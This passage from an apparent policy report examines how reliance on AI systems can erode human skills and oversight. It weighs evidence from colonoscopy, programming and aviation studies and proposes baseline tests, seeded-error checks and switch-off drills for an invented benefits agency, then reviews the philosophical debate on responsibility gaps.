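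Critics have focused on the design because the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, patient mix and season as other possible causes. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating.

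The medical importance of the fall is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the fall was mainly in less advanced growths.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

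| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study (odds ratio 0.69), although the two studies measured different things.

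The results may be compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. Even a temporary loss would matter in a sudden outage, when staff have to work without a system they were using the day before. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in detecting them. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

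Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, so the study cannot isolate the effect of AI.

Training with AI may even improve people's later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later colonoscopies by trainees who learned with AI, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In Norway, inexperienced doctors still had a higher raw detection rate after the AI was removed than before they used it, but almost all of the gain disappeared after adjusting for which doctor performed each examination. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies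 in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit or loss.

Taken together, these studies make a loss of detection skill plausible, but do not establish how common, large or lasting it is.

### Learning a skill with AI help

Evidence about newcomers is stronger because researchers have run randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The study came from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web, but only a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

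The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

Scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. Twelve programmers relied heavily on the assistant to write or fix their code, and their patterns averaged 24% to 39%. Another 12 asked about concepts or requested explanations, and their patterns averaged 65% to 86%. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may instead reflect more capable or curious programmers asking better questions.

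The trial measured learning over about an hour, and participants had less reason to master the library than they would in a job. It also did not compare AI help with help from a colleague. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agentic tools, which can do more of the programming on their own, but they did not test any.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a skill that most adults have already learned. In one of their experiments, 585 people solved fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help with the first 11. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, and the control group solved 77%.

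Most of the gap came from the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. This comparison is not randomised either, though the groups had performed similarly on a test beforehand.

A session of 10 to 15 minutes is too short to erode a skill in the way Bainbridge described. The control group had just worked through 11 problems alone, so the AI group's lower score may reflect missed practice. But missed practice also keeps newcomers from becoming experts, so both trials support Bainbridge's concern about later generations.

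### What supervising a system requires

Bainbridge gives two reasons to doubt human supervision. One, based on research from 1950, is that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. This applies poorly to the invented agency, where a caseworker opens each file and makes a decision about it.

Bainbridge's other reason applies more directly to AI. Organisations often install a system because it makes better decisions than people, or considers more factors, and then ask those people to check it. She calls this an impossible task. At most, a supervisor can judge whether the results seem acceptable.

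Supervisors who rarely do the work themselves may still be able to follow a system's output and sense that something is wrong, but struggle to find the mistake. The pilots usually noticed that an instrument was behaving strangely but often failed to work out which reading to trust. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code and least behind on questions about reading it. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so the claim about supervisors is a reasonable hypothesis rather than an established result.

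### The calculator objection

People have always given up skills when better tools arrived, usually with good reason. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy to calculators and autopilots and prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image could spend more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter.

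Protecting a skill can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right, some patients whose doctors work without AI to stay in practice will leave with an adenoma that their doctors would have found with AI.

The benefit may be smaller than the trials suggest because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, doctors in the control groups may themselves have lost skill through using AI. If their unaided detection rate had fallen by 6 points, as in Poland, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only about 2 points. Nobody has shown that this happened, but many observational studies have found no benefit from AI.

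The comparison with calculators suggests when losing a skill is safe. Anyone can check a sum on a second calculator, replace a broken one cheaply and redo the calculation if a customer disputes a bill. The benefits agency has only one fraud model. Its caseworkers have no quick way to check a flag, and a claimant who disputes a decision can't rerun the model.

### Which capabilities to protect

An organisation needs to protect any capability it requires to keep working when the system is unavailable, to supervise the system, or to hear a challenge to a decision. Van de Sande and colleagues cover the first two, writing that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the skills required when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". The third matters even when the system is working normally, because a claimant who appeals needs someone who can reconsider the evidence,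 and an officer who can only report that the model flagged the claim cannot do that.

For the invented agency, the criterion gives different answers for different skills:

| Capability | Why the agency needs it | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suspicious claims without flags | Fallback, and noticing what the model misses | A small team |
| Working out why a flag is wrong | Supervision and appeals | Every caseworker who acts on flags |
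| Weighing a claimant's evidence afresh | Appeals | Everyone who hears an appeal |
| Adding up income without a calculator | No reason | Nobody |

Whether fallback requires human skill depends on what happens if the work stops. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight can't shut down. In the example from the outcome review, investigators found 800 improper claims a year through the model's flags, so a month without fraud checks would let about 67 through. The agency might reasonably accept that loss instead of keeping a team in practice, if it decides this before an outage.

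Supervision is the hardest part of the criterion to apply, because almost any knowledge of a task could help someone to supervise it. Reviewers should ask whether a practised person would catch errors that an unpractised one would miss. If even a well-practised caseworker could not tell the model's good flags from its bad ones, training would not make her an effective check on it. The agency should then stop treating her signature as a safeguard and use another, such as random audits.

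If a skill is worth keeping, people have to use it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and some operators seem to have wanted the practice. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The agency's caseworkers could practise on the hold-out claims from its outcome review, which they handle without seeing flags. Split among 60 caseworkers, 4,000 such claims a year would give each about 67.

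None of these studies establishes whether that is enough, but aviation regulators have had to set a limit. Casner and colleagues report that pilots who carry no passengers may still fly by sight after almost two years without flying. The limit is only six months for flying by instruments, which is more cognitively demanding.

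## Tests that detect capability loss

Ordinary monitoring can miss capability loss because it measures people and an AI system together. Suppose that before launch, caseworkers at the invented benefits agency found 70 improper claims in every 4,000. A year later they find 80 with the model's flags, which a dashboard would show as an improvement. But when the agency hides the flags, the same caseworkers find only 60.

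To detect capability loss among caseworkers, the agency has to test what they can do without the model and whether they notice when it is wrong. Rao and colleagues list feedback between people and AI systems among the subjects that need more research. One participant in their workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in how people behave as they use a system.

### What an override rate can hide

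An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers reject. Under the ICO's *Human review* guidance, organisations should log each override and the reason for it. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's data protection regulator.)

At the agency, a caseworker overrides a flag when the file contradicts the model's reason for it, for instance when the model has misread a payslip. "Mistaken" here means that the reason for the flag is wrong, not that the claimant is honest, because a reasonable flag can also fall on an honest claimant.

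Suppose caseworkers override 10% of the 4,000 flags in the first year and 4% in the second. The model may have improved, or caseworkers may have stopped checking. If they never reject a sound flag, both explanations fit:

| | First year | Second year, if the model improved | Second year, if caseworkers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken flags | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Share that caseworkers catch | 80% | 80% | 32% |
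| Overrides | 400 (10%) | 160 (4%) | 160 (4%) |
| Mistaken flags that get through | 100 | 40 | 340 |

The number of overrides is the same either way, but the number of people who face an investigation because of a mistaken flag could be 40 or 340.

Override rates are still useful for deciding where to look. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they assessed its output. Their decisions may then legally count as fully automated.

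An average override rate can hide this behaviour. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the profiles of successful candidates but approves the rejection of low-scoring ones with a click. The agency should therefore break down its override rate by caseworker and type of claim. It should not set a target for the rate, because caseworkers could meet it by dismissing a few valid flags.

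### A baseline of unaided performance

The most direct test is to have people do the task without the system and compare their results with a baseline from before launch. The agency could do this in four steps:

1. Collect closed claims that investigators have checked thoroughly, including some that nobody suspected at first.
2. Before launch, ask each caseworker to pick out the suspicious claims without flags and explain each choice. Record how long this takes.
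3. Keep some of the claims unused.
4. After launch, repeat the test with the unused claims, matched for difficulty.

Prepared claims give a clearer answer than live ones because fraud is rare in live claims, and a prepared set can contain many more improper claims. The fall from 70 to 60 improper claims in 4,000 could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 32 to a rise of 12. However, people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, so caseworkers will probably do better on the prepared set than in their daily work. The scores are useful for measuring change if the mix of claims stays the same, but not for estimating how much fraud caseworkers would find during an outage.

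People can also score better on familiar tests than their skill warrants. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, warns that many hand-flown exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and recommends adding unexpected scenarios. The agency could test caseworkers with a type of fraud they have not seen before, or with a file in which two documents conflict and they have to work out which to trust.

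A lower score can have causes other than lost skill. Caseworkers may do worse on old claims because fraud has changed and they have rightly stopped looking for last year's schemes. A test could also miss a real decline, because people may try harder in a test than at work.

An organisation that did not test its staff before launch cannot recreate that baseline later. It can still test them now and watch for further decline, or compare them with staff at an office that has not yet adopted the system. New recruits are best compared with earlier recruits at the same stage. If caseworkers hired after launch do worse after 12 months than their predecessors did, the agency is failing to build the skill in its new staff.

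### Scheduled work without the system

Aviation has the most developed guidance on regular practice, partly because airline pilots get little practice in ordinary flying. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines averaged less than five minutes of manual flying per flight.

The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly manually in normal service, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, and to practise with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on factors such as weather, traffic and crew experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as 10 hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

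Its European counterpart, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), is also non-binding but more cautious. It calls for a careful assessment of when pilots should practise on commercial flights. It also recommends that airlines use flight data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise, and adjust their policies accordingly.

The agency could likewise switch off part of the automation by having the software hide the flag on some claims until the caseworker has recorded her own judgement. This would give her practice and give the agency an unaided and an aided decision on the same claim. She might put less effort into the first judgement if she knew a flag was coming, so the agency should also have some claims on which the flag never appears, such as the hold-out claims from its outcome review.

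Letting the captain choose when to practice makes practice safer, but the same discretion would bias a measurement. Caseworkers who could choose when to work unaided would probably choose quiet days and simple claims, and their results would look too good. For measurement, the software should pick the claims at random.

The agency also can't tell from live claims what fraud caseworkers missed, unless it investigates a random sample of the claims they passed. If fraud becomes less common, caseworkers will find less of it even if they haven't lost any skill. The prepared test doesn't have these problems, so the agency needs it as well as live claims.

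### Seeded errors at airports

In a seeded-error test, someone places known errors among ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. The established model is threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Regulators in many countries now require it at airports, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales find its principles in a 1964 work by Broadbent that discusses radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

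The largest relevant study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. About 3% of bags had one. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether the image was planted. If it was, she examined the bag again without it.

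To check whether the planted-image scores reflected screeners' ability to detect real items, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A screener's odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the planted-image score.

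Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, probably because some planted images were too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues had found that about a third of the planted images at one airport looked unrealistic. A screener who catches 90% of planted images will therefore probably catch less than 90% of real threats.

The average score at the European airport also rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

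These findings support the method, but they are not evidence about human oversight of AI. The X-ray machines in the study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners searched for threats themselves instead of checking automated results.

The closest equivalent for AI is "mystery shopping", which the ICO's guidance lists as an option for organisations to consider. Someone supplies deliberately misleading information to check that human reviewers are making a meaningful contribution. Neither the ICO nor any other source cited here names an organisation that does this. Some may do it privately, since an employer has little reason to publish the results.

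### Planting wrong flags at the agency

Suppose the agency gives each of its 60 caseworkers five planted files a quarter, or 300 in all. Each file describes a fictional claimant and carries a flag that the documents contradict. For example, a claimant is flagged for failing to declare a second job, but the declaration is on page three. The caseworker passes the test if she notices the mistake and dismisses the flag.

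In the first quarter, caseworkers catch 240 of the 300 (80%). A year later they catch 204 (68%), a drop of 12 percentage points. If all the results are independent, the calculation is:

- Standard error: √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 300 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 300) = 3.5 points
- 95% interval: 12 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 5 to 19 points

So the drop is probably real, but the agency cannot tell whether it is small or large.

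The results are not fully independent, so five files from one caseworker provide less information than one file from each of five caseworkers. In the extreme case, every caseworker catches either all five planted flags or none. The agency then has only 60 independent results per quarter, and the interval runs from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of 28.

Real results will fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups and 1 if they are identical. With *m* files per caseworker, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.1, this factor is 1.4, which widens the interval to about 4 to 20 points.

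This adjustment assumes that different people took the test each quarter. If the same 60 caseworkers take both tests, the agency can compare each person's score with her earlier one. This removes stable differences between people from the comparison and may narrow the interval again.

Results can also cluster by file. If all 60 caseworkers see the same five files in one quarter and a different five in the other, the comparison uses only ten files, and the drop might have occurred only because the later five were harder. The agency should draw files from a large pool and reuse some of the earlier ones with caseworkers who have not seen them.

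Five files are too few to judge one caseworker. Someone who catches 80% of mistaken flags in the long run has a 26% chance of catching three or fewer out of five. If all 60 caseworkers were that good, about 16 of them would still score 60% or less. A caseworker who catches only half of mistaken flags has a 19% chance of catching four or five.

Buser and colleagues measured the same problem at the airport using reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. In the early periods, when the images were harder, screeners each needed roughly 100 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. At 20 files a year, a caseworker would need more than ten years to see that many. The agency's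 figures would differ, but if its files worked like the early airport images, a score based on five files would have a reliability of only about 0.1.

The agency cannot plant many more files, because a caseworker handles only about 17 real flagged claims a quarter, so five planted files already make up nearly a quarter of the flagged files she sees. The planted files also make mistaken flags more common than usual, which may keep her more alert and make the catch rate look better than it is.

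The agency also needs to plant some valid flags. Otherwise a caseworker could get a perfect score by dismissing every flag. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so their scores have this weakness.

The agency can use the catch rate to interpret its override rate. Suppose the catch rate fell from 80% to 68% while overrides fell from 400 to 160. If caseworkers catch real mistaken flags as often as planted ones, there were 400 ÷ 0.80 = 500 mistaken flags in the first year and 160 ÷ 0.68 = 235 in the second. The model improved, but the caseworkers got worse at checking it. An outcome review would have found an improvement, because about 75 mistaken flags got through, down from 100. The number that got through could be higher, since planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as they were at the airport.

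A lower catch rate could reflect either lost skill or automation bias. The agency could tell them apart by returning some missed files to the caseworkers, telling them the flag is wrong, and asking why. If most caseworkers then find the mistake, they still have the skill.

### Switch-off drills

Seeded errors reveal whether people can supervise a system, but not whether the organisation could work without it. A drill tests this by turning the system off for a limited time. At the agency, it could work like this:

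1. Choose a team and a period, and decide what would end the drill early.
2. Hide the flags, while the model keeps running in the background.
3. Have staff pick out suspicious claims using the written fallback procedure.
4. Record how long the changeover took, how large the backlog became and what staff could not get access to.
5. Afterwards, investigate the claims that the model flagged and staff did not, along with a random sample of the rest.

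A drill can uncover problems that no test of individual skill would find. The fallback procedure may refer to a form that no longer exists, or staff may be unable to open scanned documents without the vendor's software. To find these problems, the agency has to run part of the drill with everything the vendor supplies turned off.

Short drills are easier to pass than real outages. The agency receives about 160 claims per working day, so at 15 extra minutes each, a one-day drill adds 40 minutes of work per caseworker. Caseworkers can absorb that by staying late or postponing other tasks, but in a month-long outage they would have to do the postponed tasks too. A drill should last long enough to show the backlog, or the agency should at least calculate the effects of a longer outage. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the alternative would be needed while developers fix the system.

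Staff who know the date can prepare, so an announced drill mainly tests the procedure. An unannounced drill is closer to a real failure but riskier. The agency should try one only after fixing the problems found in an announced drill. If an outage could injure someone, as in a hospital, a simulation is a better choice.

### Staffing and training records

Personnel records already contain some warning signs. The agency could count how many caseworkers have chosen claims without using the flags in the past six months, how many joined after launch and have never done so, and how many could hear an appeal without help. If 24 of the 60 caseworkers joined after launch and have had no unaided practice, 40% of the staff may never have learned the fallback task.

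These indicators cost little, but they measure exposure rather than ability. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office on airport screeners, says that officials at nine airports described screeners learning some new procedures by reading a description in a binder and signing it. A training record would have shown this training as complete, but officers said that it did not ensure that they understood how to apply the change.

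Staff shortages can also leave too little time for practice. Personnel at eight of the ten airports GAO contacted said they sometimes had difficulty completing required training because they had too few officers to staff the checkpoints as well. An organisation that cuts jobs after adopting AI could face the same problem, so reviewers should check whether it has set aside paid time for unaided work.

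### Objections to testing staff

Employees may reasonably resent planted false files, which can seem like entrapment. The agency can announce the test, explain its purpose and consult staff representatives before it begins, without revealing which files are false. The screeners at the European airport knew that planted images were used to monitor their performance, but not which bags would contain one. Caseworkers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which makes it a less accurate measure of ordinary work, though claimants benefit from the extra care.

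Surveillance is a more serious concern, because managers may start using a test of the whole system to rank individuals. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires extra training for any screener who falls below a target in a single month. A month may be too short to judge anyone fairly. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 345 planted images per half-year, or about 58 a month, when roughly 100 are needed for even a first indication. The agency's five files a quarter would be too few to justify any decision about an individual.

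A planted error could also harm a real claimant, who might lose money or face an investigation if the agency put a false flag on a genuine claim and the caseworker missed it. The agency should therefore use fictional claimants and have the software block any resulting payment, letter or referral. It should also keep the planted files out of its fraud statistics and any data used to retrain the model.

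Even with these precautions, the test takes time away from real claims. If a planted file takes half an hour, 300 of them take 150 hours each quarter. Caseworkers might also handle a real claimant carelessly if they decide that an odd file must be a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar risk in baggage screening, where screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no image was planted. Caseworkers should treat every file as genuine until the software identifies it as a test.

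People may learn the test instead of the task. Airport screeners sometimes recognise planted images because they look artificial, and caseworkers could learn that planted flags always involve payslips. The agency can vary the errors, base them on mistakes the model has made, and retire the ones that almost everyone catches. It should also compare the results with those from a different kind of test, as airports do with covert tests. If scores on planted files rise while unaided performance falls, caseworkers may have learned to recognise the planted errors.

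### Who should run the tests and see the results

The manager of the fraud unit should not run the tests, because a good result makes the manager look good. GAO reports that in 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been testing their own colleagues. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, which suggested that the earlier results had been too favourable. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

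Insiders can also be stricter than outsiders. When TSA staff took over a different test from a contractor in 2010, pass rates fell, and officials said this was because the new examiners scored less flexibly. A change of examiner can therefore look like a change in skill, so an organisation that switches examiners should have both score some of the same work.

At the agency, a small group outside the fraud unit could run the programme, and experienced investigators could help write realistic files. The software company could supply examples of the model's known mistakes, but it should not choose the final set because it has an interest in showing that human review works. An outside body could check the quality of the files. The contractor QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it does this for airport images in the UK, on behalf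 of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry.

The group also needs to track which teams take the test. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no planted-image results in 2013, so the TSA could not be sure that screeners there were getting the extra training they needed. The TSA has since acted on GAO's recommendation to collect complete results. If the agency's busiest office skips the test, the average could look good only because that office's results are missing.

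Each caseworker should see her own results soon after each file, with an explanation of what she missed. Managers and the body that reviews the system should see results only for groups large enough to be meaningful, with the uncertainty. If a caseworker repeatedly misses serious errors, a trainer could offer her a longer, open assessment, and the agency should base any decision about her job on that assessment, not on the planted files.

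## Responsibility gaps and how a review finds them

If a seeded-error test finds that caseworkers at the invented benefits agency catch 68% of mistaken flags, reviewers know that about a third get through, but not who should answer to a claimant who loses money because of one. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer but no person or body meets the conditions for answering. Philosophers have argued for more than 20 years about whether AI creates such gaps. Reviewers can't settle that debate, but they can use its concepts to work out who knew about an error, who could have prevented it and who had to explain it.

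### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea for machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she has control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives in light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results if it works as specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers.
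3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so the manufacturer can no longer predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator can't do so either, because no manual describes the new behaviour. If the machine uses a neural network, nobody can look inside it and read what it has learned.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility.

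One of his examples is a set of lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since installation.

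Accidents without a culprit are not new. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that such cases will become common, because he thinks people will not give up machines that learn.

An obvious remedy is to have a person check the machine's output. Matthias considers this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He replies that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. This reply doesn't fit the benefits agency, whose caseworkers can read the files, even if they can't always judge the flags.

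### Is it enough to know the error rate?

Much of the dispute is about what a person has to know to be responsible. In an earlier example, 500 of the agency's 4,000 flags a year were mistaken. An agency that runs the right tests can estimate that number, but it can't tell in advance which claimants will be wrongly flagged.

Matthias doesn't think statistical knowledge is enough to answer the question of responsibility. In a footnote, he considers the fact that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, and writes that this doesn't help because it is no guarantee against errors.

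*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, takes the opposite view. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She couldn't steer during the seizure or have known when it would happen, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. It holds a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon responsible for civilian deaths for the same reason, and it doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse when someone's role required them to find out.

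The chapter's view is more convincing for an organisation that makes thousands of decisions. The agency chose to use the model and can set the threshold for a flag, so it largely controls how many honest people the model flags, even if it can't control which ones. Matthias's third premise is also weaker here if the model stays fixed between updates, because the agency can test each version before using it.

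However, the chapter concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Reviewers then have to decide which tests it would have been reasonable to run. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that society already accepts some accidents without a culprit, such as a bridge collapsing although everyone took reasonable precautions. In their view, AI can be treated the same way if its risks are as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to assuming what Simpson and Müller need to prove. The debate is precisely about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

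### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps. The examples below apply their categories to the agency.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because she intended the harm or could have foreseen and prevented it | An update causes mistaken flags that no reasonable test would have found |
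| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her reasons to others | A caseworker can't tell a claimant why the model flagged him |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its conduct to a forum | The agency can't tell parliament how the model works, because the software company won't disclose it |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | The data team believes that its job is only to keep the model running |

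A culpability gap gives people less reason to prevent mistakes, because they can avoid blame for them. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation.

Moral accountability is less threatening than blame, since people routinely ask each other why they did something, often just to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and can't explain the diagnosis to her patient. She may have done nothing wrong, but the patient still has no explanation.

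Gaps in public accountability often have organisational causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, drawing on work by Zouridis and colleagues, discuss how automation moves discretion within government. Officials who met citizens in person used to make many of the judgements. Now the IT specialists who translate legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data hold much of that power, and few outsiders examine their work. Some of these specialists work for private contractors. Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes contractors for US state welfare systems who could not or would not explain the systems' failures. Agencies also pass data to each other, so a citizen who finds an error may not know which agency to approach.

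Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that large bureaucracies can produce responsibility gaps with simple software, or even without any. A review that covered only machine-learning systems would therefore miss some of these gaps.

The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following Van de Poel and Sand, distinguish people who don't realise they have a duty from people who know their duty but lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. A soldier may know the laws of war but break them with a new weapon because he has had too little training or can't resist pressure from his superiors. The two cases need different remedies, since telling someone about her duty won't help if she lacks training.

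This fourth category is very broad. A manager who ignores a known hazard is negligent whether or not AI is involved, and calling that negligence a gap adds little. Reviewers should use the category only if they can name the duty and the person who should have had it.

### The case against responsibility gaps

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technologies. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. The agency would then have to ask whether 500 mistaken flags a year are acceptable,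 and whether anyone decided that they were.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that there is too much responsibility. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would find it callous if the driver called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, even though he doesn't deserve blame. More generally, he thinks a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

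When a self-driving vehicle crashes, many people may meet both conditions, including its engineers, testers and users. Kiener argues that two people can each be fully answerable for the same death, because responsibility isn't divided into smaller shares as more people are involved. A smaller causal contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but does not remove it.

Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. He presents it as the best explanation of what people owe each other after an accident, and some philosophers disagree. Shoemaker, for example, holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Even if Kiener is right, there could still be a culpability gap, since a dozen people could owe an explanation without any of them deserving blame.

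When too many parties owe a claimant an answer, he can have much the same trouble getting one as when too few do, because each can send him to someone else.

Another sceptical position is that gaps exist but don't matter much. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), quotes Königs's view that if gaps occur, "we need not be too concerned about them". Champagne argues that this is incoherent because a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity.

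The argument from definition is weak because it leaves open how serious the problem is. Champagne argues more convincingly that blame deters people from causing harm and that a gap removes this deterrent. But he thinks gaps arise only with machines that are autonomous in a strict sense, similar to having free will, and that nobody has built such machines yet. On his account, the agency's fraud model would not create a gap.

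*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a gap need not be a moral tragedy, because the purposes of blame, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity, can be achieved without it. A programmer can fix the fault, and a funeral can honour a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. The agency could likewise correct the model, pay the claimant what it owes him and apologise, all without blaming anyone. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) even argues that people should sometimes welcome gaps.

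The sceptics have a strong case that there is no culpability gap when an agency knows its error rate. Their arguments are weaker against the other gaps. The agency can only correct the model and apologise if someone notices the error, and a claimant who can't get an explanation is unlikely to be satisfied by a philosophical argument that several people owe him one.

### Many hands and misplaced blame

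Reviewers can easily mistake a complicated case for a true gap. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. According to the Cambridge chapter, the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers had not given the captain a warning light. Several people were each responsible for part of the disaster, though no single person was responsible for all of it.

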